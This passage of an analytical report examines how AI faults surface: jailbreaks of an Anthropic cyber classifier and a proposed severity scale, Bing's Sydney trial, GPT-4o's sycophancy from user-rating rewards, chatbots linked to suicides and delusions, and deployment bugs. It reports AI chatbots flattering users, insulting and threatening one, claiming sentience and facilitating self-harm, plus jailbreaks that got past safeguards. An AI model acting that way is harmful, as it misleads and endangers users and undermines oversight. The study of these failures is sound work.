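Anthropic's defence depends on how its classifiers work. They sort cyber requests by risk, from clearly harmless work to clearly criminal uses such as building ransomware. *Dual-use* work, which helps both attackers and defenders, falls in between. Some of it is high-risk, such as writing exploits, and some is low-risk, such as finding flaws that other available models can already find. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request that looks slightly safer than it is will still be blocked. Anthropic calls this band of probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

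A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifier without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a *minor* jailbreak, because the user only gets material in the safety margin, which the company blocked out of caution. It treats narrow jailbreaks that reach something harmful as more serious, usually rating them low to moderate in severity, and is most concerned about universal jailbreaks.

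Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. That fits most of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but the exploit is harder to class that way. In a later post describing the classifiers, Anthropic listed exploit development as high-risk dual use, which it expects Fable 5 to block, and said that it blocks automatic exploit generation. By that list, at least one of Amazon's results was more than minor. Anthropic can reply that the exploit was trivial, since even Haiku could write it, but the classifier still let through a kind of output that Anthropic meant it to block.

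UK AISI's jailbreak is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement on 12 June that it had received no report of a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result, only of harmless responses and minor findings. Three days earlier, Davies had described his team's results as malicious. The two statements could both be true if the intent was malicious but the answers were no more useful than what other models provide. Neither party has published enough for outsiders to tell.

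A large safety margin also gives public testers more harmless bypasses to find, because the developer blocks more harmless requests. A headline can make each one look like a failure of the safeguards. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", but he did not say how far the bypass went.

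### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Amazon's red team helped improve the protections, according to AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, almost 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

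In the exposure model, the withdrawal cut the repair lag, *L*, to about a day. If Anthropic had left Fable 5 online while it trained the classifier, *L* would have been nearly three weeks, and if the government had not intervened, Anthropic might have decided that no repair was needed. But the model counts only harm from the fault, and the withdrawal also did harm. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. According to SiliconANGLE, British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. Members of Project Glasswing also lost Mythos 5, which some were using to protect critical systems.

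The 99% figure applies only to single attempts with one technique. If attempts were independent and the classifier stopped exactly 99% of them, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but a hundred blocked requests from one account would be easy for Anthropic to detect. A reworded version of the technique might also succeed more often than the original. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) explains. A developer can therefore block individual jailbreaks but cannot remove the weakness that makes them possible.

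Anthropic says the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When that happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The company gave no figure for these extra false alarms, which can easily outnumber the cases of misuse that a classifier stops. To take invented numbers, if one coding request in 100,000 is an attempt at misuse and the new classifier wrongly flags an extra 1% of the others, it would flag about 1,000 more harmless requests for every attempt at misuse.

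The safeguards had been strict from the start. The day after launch, a writer for Understanding AI tried asking "What is protein?" and used the question in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* to show how sensitive the filters were. AWS's developer guide, *Claude Fable 5*, warns that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on previous Claude models and recommends that software handle refusals as normal responses. Resilient Cyber's article reports that after Fable 5 returned, the classifier switched the writer to Opus 4.8 when he asked for recent research on jailbreaks.

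Moussouris had predicted in June that the reported behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. Anthropic's 99% figure is evidence against the first claim, but the false alarms support the second. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that the harm falls on organisations that will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can turn to foreign models or ones with downloadable weights. Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, weighed the trade-off differently. She wrote in the AWS statement that defenders need time to protect their systems before adversaries get the same abilities, and that Opus 4.8 is a very good model to fall back on.

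Whether the repair was worth its drawbacks depends on how much the reported technique would have helped an attacker. If Anthropic's own tests are right, it would have helped very little, and the company made a useful product worse to block something that several other models still provide. Anthropic still had a good reason to make the repair, because it needed the government to lift the order.

### A scale for severity

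During the dispute, nobody had an agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

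| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools, including weaker models, do as much | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort turns a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
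| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

Assessors score capability gain first, and a score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0. Otherwise, they may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, if the developer has no quick remedy, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with others.

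In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a new capability and so scored above zero. Today the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. The assessor therefore records CJS-0 without considering how easy the jailbreak is to use or how many people know about it.

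By the same rule, Amazon's finding would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct, even though the technique was easy to use. If the bypass opened up the abilities of Mythos, as Sacks described, the finding would score high on the first axis and probably rank near the top of the scale. With the scale, the two sides would have seen exactly where they disagreed, but someone would still have had to measure the capability gain, and in June only Anthropic published a measurement.

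Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense for a single case, but across the industry, every weakly guarded model raises the baseline and so lowers the score of the next jailbreak in another model. If each developer tolerates whatever its competitors already allow, attackers can gain considerable abilities without anyone recording a severe jailbreak.

A jailbreak scores zero on the discoverability axis if a trusted tester reports it in confidence, and gets the full score if someone posts it on social media. People who publish the jailbreaks they find therefore make each one more dangerous until the developer fixes it.

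Resilient Cyber's article compares the proposal with CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale that security teams have used to rate software vulnerabilities for nearly two decades. CVSS gave them a common way to describe severity, but its scores don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does, and the US government has stopped using it to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. The danger of a jailbreak also depends on the system, and is far lower in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that can change a company's live systems. The article also objects that AI companies would own the scale that grades their own products, and suggests giving it to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. Its author acknowledges that he is a founding member of OWASP's competing project, but the conflict of interest he describes also made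 Anthropic's evidence hard to accept in June.

Anthropic has also promised to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks immediately "upon confirmation of severity", and to monitor the main channels for reports around the clock. These measures should shorten the delay before a repair once the company accepts that a jailbreak is severe. They would not have helped with the Amazon report, which Anthropic received promptly and considered minor.

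### Since July

No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was known when Anthropic announced its return, and none seems to have become public since. FAR.AI's test in July also found none. This is encouraging, given UK AISI's progress before launch, but an attacker who had a universal jailbreak would keep quiet, and a responsible tester would report it privately.

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, the bug bounty website, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic does not appear to have published any results, so outsiders cannot tell whether researchers have submitted few reports, many minor ones, or a serious one that the company has since fixed.

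Anthropic has made some progress on false alarms in biology, but not in cybersecurity. According to its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the company consulted outside experts, rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, and retrained it to allow more harmless uses while still catching dangerous ones. Users had faced the classifier's mistakes since launch.

Anthropic has promised the US government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with time to attack both before broad release. The government had taken part in testing Fable 5, and a source close to Anthropic said the government knew the launch date and did not object. Earlier access will help only if the two sides also agree beforehand which findings would be serious enough to delay a launch.

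## Limited trials that showed the fault and did not stop the launch

An early finding prevents harm only if somebody delays or changes the launch because of it. In two well-documented cases, a small group found a fault before the wide release and the launch still went ahead. A chatbot that Microsoft was testing in India insulted a user eleven weeks before the company opened its preview of the new Bing in February 2023. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt that an update to GPT-4o was slightly off, and OpenAI then released it to everyone. Both cases count against the claim that a full release reveals faults sooner, because a small group found the fault first. They are also a problem for advocates of staged release, because the early warnings did not stop either launch.

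### Bing's chatbot in India

Microsoft began testing a chat feature, code-named Sydney, in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user named Deepa Gupta complained about it on Microsoft's support forum. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy of the complaint. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the chatbot turned rude when Gupta compared it to a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, it answered that this was "a useless action", that nobody would listen, and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed".

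The customer service representative who replied on the forum did not understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). A second user, who had access from December to early January, added similar replies to the thread (The Decoder, *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*).

Fortune could not confirm that Gupta's exchange was authentic. But someone forging it in November would have had to guess the tone the chatbot would take with journalists the following February. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* says Gupta became aggressive too, swearing at the chatbot and threatening it. The exchange therefore doesn't represent ordinary use well, but a company releasing a chatbot worldwide should expect some users to swear at it.

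### The preview and the cap on long chats

The preview opened on 7 February 2023, and screenshots of strange replies soon spread. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, told The Ringer (2023) that these screenshots led him to test the chatbot's limits himself. He talked to it for about two hours on the evening of 14 February. It told him that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. The Times ran the story on its front page.

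Microsoft's explanation was that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. The product's design makes this plausible. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), Bing sends the model each new message together with the recent conversation, some standing instructions and the top search results. An angry message can draw an angry reply, and both then become part of the input for the next reply, so the quarrel can make up more and more of the input as the chat goes on.

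Microsoft thought at first that most people would not run into this, because it took a lot of prompting. But within days of Roose's conversation, it limited the number of turns (one question and one reply) in a chat. The limit ended conversations before they could drift, but did not change the model. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney.

### "Earlier models"

When reporters found Gupta's post, Microsoft replied that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", and that it had used what it learned from those trials in the preview. If the models were different, the trial did not prove that the new product had a fault, but it was still a strong hint, and a developer that has seen one version threaten a user can check whether the next one does.

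According to Roose (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up this joint board's processes in 2021 to review new models before release. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that a small test had "mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

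GPT-4 also powered the new Bing, so at least some of the Indian trial involved a system closely related to the product that Microsoft launched in February. Nobody has established whether Gupta was talking to that system.

Kokotajlo also said that the board learned of the tests through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider rollout. Microsoft's second statement, as Roose quotes it, did not address that point. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker investigation in which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mention the missing review in many hours of briefings to the company's directors. One director heard about it from an employee as she was leaving a meeting.

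Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, wrote by contrast that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". In a fuller version, quoted by readers under a post by Marcus, he called the behaviour "a genuine surprise" and said his team had been concentrating on accuracy, responsible-AI issues and security. He later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases. But Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive replies dating back to November. Both accounts could be true if the people tuning the model and the people deciding on the launch knew different things.

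Microsoft may have received another warning before the launch. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. "Bizarre" could describe many kinds of response, so it is hard to say how closely the warning matched what Roose saw.

### Could a laboratory have found it?

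Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft had already worked with OpenAI on red-teaming GPT-4 since late summer 2022, and its experts had red-teamed Bing itself in many further rounds before the preview.

Scott's claim is still too strong. One man produced the most famous example in a single evening, without special tools. He had seen the screenshots, so he knew what to try, and many others were trying at the same time, so it was harder than his success suggests. But a company that paid twenty people to hold two-hour conversations, and told some of them to be rude, would have had a good chance of seeing the chatbot misbehave. Microsoft later automated something similar. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, another model played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results.

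The Indian trial put the chatbot in front of real users with their own purposes and tempers, and at least two of them encountered the fault and described it in writing. Even if Scott was right about laboratories, his point does not apply to this trial.

The preview was also limited. Microsoft admitted people from a waitlist and said it limited numbers so it could deal with misuse before the broader release. By that standard the preview worked, since the company learned about the problem with long chats and capped them while most of the public was still waiting. A small group in India reported the Sydney fault first, and members of the limited preview then made it famous, although it is often remembered as a fault that only the public could find.

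### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

The GPT-4o update came from a company with far better measurements, and the measurements were part of the trouble.

To make a chat model, OpenAI trains a base model on good example answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much weight to give each one.

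OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval.

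A small calculation shows how a change of weights can do this. The scores below are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own.

| Answer to a weak business idea | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total with thumbs at 20% | Total with thumbs at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Training favours the frank answer when the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total and the flattering one when it makes up 50%, with the switch at 37.5%. The answers are the same in both cases, and the primary signal still scores the frank one higher. This can happen without anyone intending flattery, and while the model continues to score well in mathematics and coding.

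In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### What the reviewers saw before launch

OpenAI made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users in an A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the clear winner was a version called HH inside the company. Four employees told them that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

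The model also generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Anthropic, a rival, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. At OpenAI, the safety checks that could block a launch concentrated on malicious users rather than the well-meaning users whom a flattering chatbot harms.

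In another check, which staff called the "vibe check", people who knew the intended behaviour well talked to the model and judged how it felt. Some reported that it felt slightly off.

Accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel specifically to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI has an interest in describing the warning as mild, and staff who saw the launch go wrong may remember their objections as sharper than they were. Either way, the company knew that some of its most experienced testers were unhappy, and by its own account it launched because the users in the trial had responded well.

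The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints began right away. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which softened the effect. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about a day. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

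The testers' doubts look stronger in hindsight than they did before the launch. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it has not said how often testers had doubts about versions that turned out fine. If testers always have some doubts, a rule that any doubt stops a launch would stop every launch. But instead of cancelling, OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a week to find out what the testers had noticed. A first test for sycophancy can be done without users, by showing the model the same bad plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and comparing its two verdicts.

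### Why the stages failed

A staged release can fail because the early users differ from the eventual public and never trigger the fault. It can also fail because the developer's measurements cannot detect the fault when it occurs, or because the people who understand the fault have no authority to act on it and the people in charge do nothing.

Adding more users to a trial can fix only one problem, unrepresentative users, and only if the new users differ from the existing ones. Unrepresentative users were not the main problem in either case. The Indian trial included users who provoked the chatbot, and OpenAI tested HH on ordinary ChatGPT users.

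Bing's trial failed in what it measured and in how complaints were handled. Parakhin's team was watching for other problems, so it did not notice the insults. Gupta's complaint reached a representative who could not act on it. If Kokotajlo's account is right, similar reports also reached a board set up to act on them, and it let the rollout continue. Extending the trial to ten more countries would probably have produced more forum posts without stopping the launch.

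With GPT-4o, the measurement counted the model's fault, flattery, as a success, which was worse than missing it. Users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up and came back the next day. Suppose that 55% of users prefer the flattering version in a comparison. The margin of error is about one percentage point with 10,000 votes and about a tenth of a point with a million, so testing on a hundred times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

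The testers who did the vibe check did notice the fault, but they couldn't stop the launch. OpenAI had no rule that let a personality problem block a launch, so the decision-makers could treat the testers' unease as advice and overrule it.

### What the complaints added to the ratings

Two days of full release made the fault clear when the A/B test had not. The public response contained information that the ratings lacked. The larger number of users probably does not explain the difference, since even a test on a thousandth of ChatGPT's weekly users would have included 500,000 people.

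A thumbs-up records that one person liked one answer, but not why. That person has seen only their own conversation, so if ChatGPT calls them a genius, they may well believe it. The fault becomes obvious when people compare their conversations and find that ChatGPT calls everybody a genius. Ratings of single answers are badly suited to catching indiscriminate praise, because it is a pattern across many answers.

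Users who complained also ran their own tests. The cereal question was a small experiment with a known right answer, since a chatbot that says soggy cereal has potential will say the same about anything. Counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings include such an experiment only if a user happens to try one, and then the result is averaged with all the other ratings.

Averages also hide strong objections from a minority. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people in the A/B test had liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. Both groups may have reported their feelings accurately. If most users mildly enjoy a change and a few find it alarming, the average goes up, but the developer still needs to hear why the few are alarmed. Bing's first week showed the same pattern. Microsoft reported that 71% of ratings for its AI-written answers were positive, and admitted in the same post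 that long chats could go wrong.

People also knew about the update because Altman had announced it on X the day the rollout finished, praising its intelligence and personality. People in an A/B test usually don't know they have a new version, so they are less likely to blame it for a change in tone or to ask friends whether they noticed it too.

A developer could do all of this with a few thousand volunteers instead of 500 million users. It could tell them that the version is new, give them a place to talk to one another, ask them to try bad ideas on it, and read what they write. OpenAI's remedies went partly in this direction. It promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing, and in some cases an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback before a launch. Those volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, so the alpha phase would have to supplement a random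 sample rather than replace it.

### Publicity as a way to force action

A supporter of full release can accept all of this and still argue that public outcry is what protects people. Gupta's report got a puzzled reply from customer service, while Roose's led to a change in the product within days. OpenAI overruled testers who raised doubts privately, then gave way over a weekend when the public raised the same doubts. If developers ignore private warnings, a trial that produces only private warnings is worthless.

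This describes the two cases largely correctly, and it is a better argument than the claim that the public finds more faults. But it means that the small group found the fault, and that the argument for release depends on pressure to get it repaired.

The Bing case shows that such pressure does not require a full release. Everybody who embarrassed Microsoft in February 2023 was using a limited preview, whose members included reporters free to publish what they saw. A developer could arrange the same for any trial, but would have to accept some bad headlines before launch.

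Public complaints also led to only a partial fix. After the outcry OpenAI went back from HH to GG, the version from late March, but GG was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The complaints had been about HH. Removing it dealt with the embarrassment but left a milder form of the fault in place for hundreds of millions of people, some of whom later came to serious harm.

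The best argument for finding faults through public release is that the alternative, giving someone inside the company the power to block a launch, is weak. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good. But the Deployment Safety Board already had the job of reviewing models before release, and Microsoft ran its test in India without asking it. Kokotajlo said that such protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down at OpenAI. Outsiders therefore have some reason to trust press coverage more than a company's internal rules.

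A developer can open its internal process to outside pressure without releasing the product to everyone. If OpenAI had published its testers' doubts about HH alongside the favourable ratings a week before the rollout, journalists and users would have known what to ask about, and the company would have had to explain in advance why it was going ahead.

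## Faults that wide use does not reveal within days

The faults that users found within days in Tay, Galactica and AI Overviews were visible in a single exchange, so one person could notice them without knowing what others had seen. They fitted in a screenshot and were funny or shocking enough to draw attention to whoever posted them. Even GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI rolled back within days, became widely known through single questions such as the one about the soggy cereal cafe.

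A fault without these features can last for months on a product with hundreds of millions of users. It may do harm slowly, in conversations nobody else reads, or make a small share of answers slightly worse. In the exposure model, *d* (the chance that an occurrence leads to recognition) is then close to zero, and even a huge number of users may not make up for it.

### Harm that builds up in private

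Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* (Duffy, 2025) reports that he had used ChatGPT for just over six months. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) calls the suit the first of its kind against the company. By then, GPT-4o, the version the suit concerns, had been public for more than 15 months, and ChatGPT for almost 33 months. Another chatbot company, Character.AI, had faced a similar suit since the previous autumn, and the judge had let most of that family's claims proceed.

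Raine died 13 days before OpenAI began rolling out the update that users mocked for its flattery, so the outcry concerned a later version than any he had used. CafeMom's *Parent Sue OpenAI After Teen Son Dies by Suicide* (2025) reports that his parents' lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the family learned of ChatGPT's role "only by chance". Few people are in a position to notice this kind of harm, because the user may trust the chatbot more as things get worse and relatives don't see the conversations.

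The parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him detailed information about ways to harm himself, and displaced his family and friends, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025). OpenAI replied in court that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, Claims Journal (2025) reported. OpenAI added that he had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

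Both sides could be right about the transcripts, since a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times over months of conversation and still give harmful replies. It is harder to tell whether the chatbot caused the death, because the transcripts cannot show what would have happened without it.

More suits followed, including seven in November 2025. By 1 December 2026, a San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family of a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026 filed one of them in October. They say they went three months without information while the police examined his devices. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would shield it from the stricter standards of product liability law.

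Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Those eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also cite its models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent. These remain allegations, and OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment until the courts have heard the facts.

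### What the chat logs show

Research took even longer than the lawsuits. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) came out in March 2026, 22 months after GPT-4o's release. The researchers believe it is the first in-depth study of conversations in which chatbots reinforced delusions. Earlier work included a report on a single patient and a review of psychiatrists' notes, which found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have been harmful.

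Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them members of a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21.2% the chatbot described itself as sentient or implied that it was. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long.

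The researchers also confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

Much of this would be hard to see in a short test. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the average was about 82, so the shorter half of the 4,761 conversations held less than 9% of all the messages. *DelusionEval* (2026), a project to measure such behaviour, notes that existing collections of general chat logs do not capture long exchanges with vulnerable people. A developer who tests a new model on such a collection could therefore get a reassuring result. In February 2026, more than three years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was working on tests that simulate extended conversations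 about mental health.

The logs show what the chatbots wrote to these people, and journalists had independently confirmed some of the events they describe. Because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion, the logs cannot be used to estimate how common such cases are. It is also impossible to tell cause from effect in the logs. A chatbot's declarations of love may keep a person talking, or a person who is already deeply attached may both talk longer and prompt such declarations.

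Companies hold the data that could answer the first question, and Moore and colleagues urge them to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. People would still need to check the results of any automated search of those records. In this study, the language model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and the researchers agreed with it on only 82 of them.

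### Claude's bad August

Some faults escape notice even though users complain about them in public. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how three infrastructure bugs overlapped and made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The longest-lasting bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic sent far more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, though on Google's cloud service the share of requests affected stayed below 0.0004%. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server, and their follow-up messages were likely to go there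 too. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began, and finished rolling out the fix two weeks later.

The other two bugs began on 25 August. The first occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and Anthropic removed it after eight days. The second came from a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips, and sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. Anthropic undid the change that triggered it for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. The stray characters were the most conspicuous symptom of the three bugs, and Anthropic removed that bug first. This is consistent with visible faults being easier to trace, but three bugs are too few to prove it.

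Users complained throughout, but each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that this produced "a confusing mix of reports". With the compiler bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

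Anthropic's own tests did not catch the faults either. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark scores barely changed. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

An overall average can hide a routing fault. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of ordinary answers disappoint users, and 20% of misrouted ones do. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate of disappointment rises from 5% to 5.12%, which would look like noise. If 16% are misrouted, it reaches 7.4%. An engineer who compared the two groups of servers would see 20% against 5% on the first day, but only someone who already suspected the routing would think to compare them.

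Users' reports did help in the end. The volume of complaints alerted Anthropic to a problem, and in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanks users for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs. Better tests might also have caught at least one of the bugs earlier. Mike Hearn, a commenter whom InfoQ quotes, was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check small pieces of a program automatically.

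Something similar happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in March and April 2026. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another had a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. The third added an instruction to be brief, which made the model worse at coding. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March, but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, and its staff could not reproduce the problems. It fixed the last of them on 20 April. It credited users who sent reports through its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples, and it promised to introduce risky changes gradually.

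### Goblins

OpenAI took about four months to find out why ChatGPT had begun mentioning goblins more often. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked it to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. The increase did not look alarming, and the models kept the habit.

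The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and OpenAI investigated again, this time separating answers by the personality that users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI then found that a reward signal meant to encourage nerdiness had been giving higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. The habit had spread beyond that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's own answers as training material.

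OpenAI dropped the personality and the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees noticed its goblins as soon as they began testing it, because by then they knew what to look for.

The goblin case is an example of a fault that is invisible in any single answer. Hundreds of millions of people could each see an occasional goblin metaphor and find it charming. The public contributed only a vague complaint about tone, and it took one employee's hunch and a word count to identify the habit. The metaphors were harmless, and a harmful habit might have received more attention in November.

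### What early counts leave out

These delays matter to anyone who counts public failures to estimate how often AI systems go wrong. Many failures reach a public list soon after a release because they were easy to notice and report. In August 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok briefly answered some users with gibberish. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) logs this as an AI incident because it confused people and disrupted the service, so a simple count gives it the same weight as a death.

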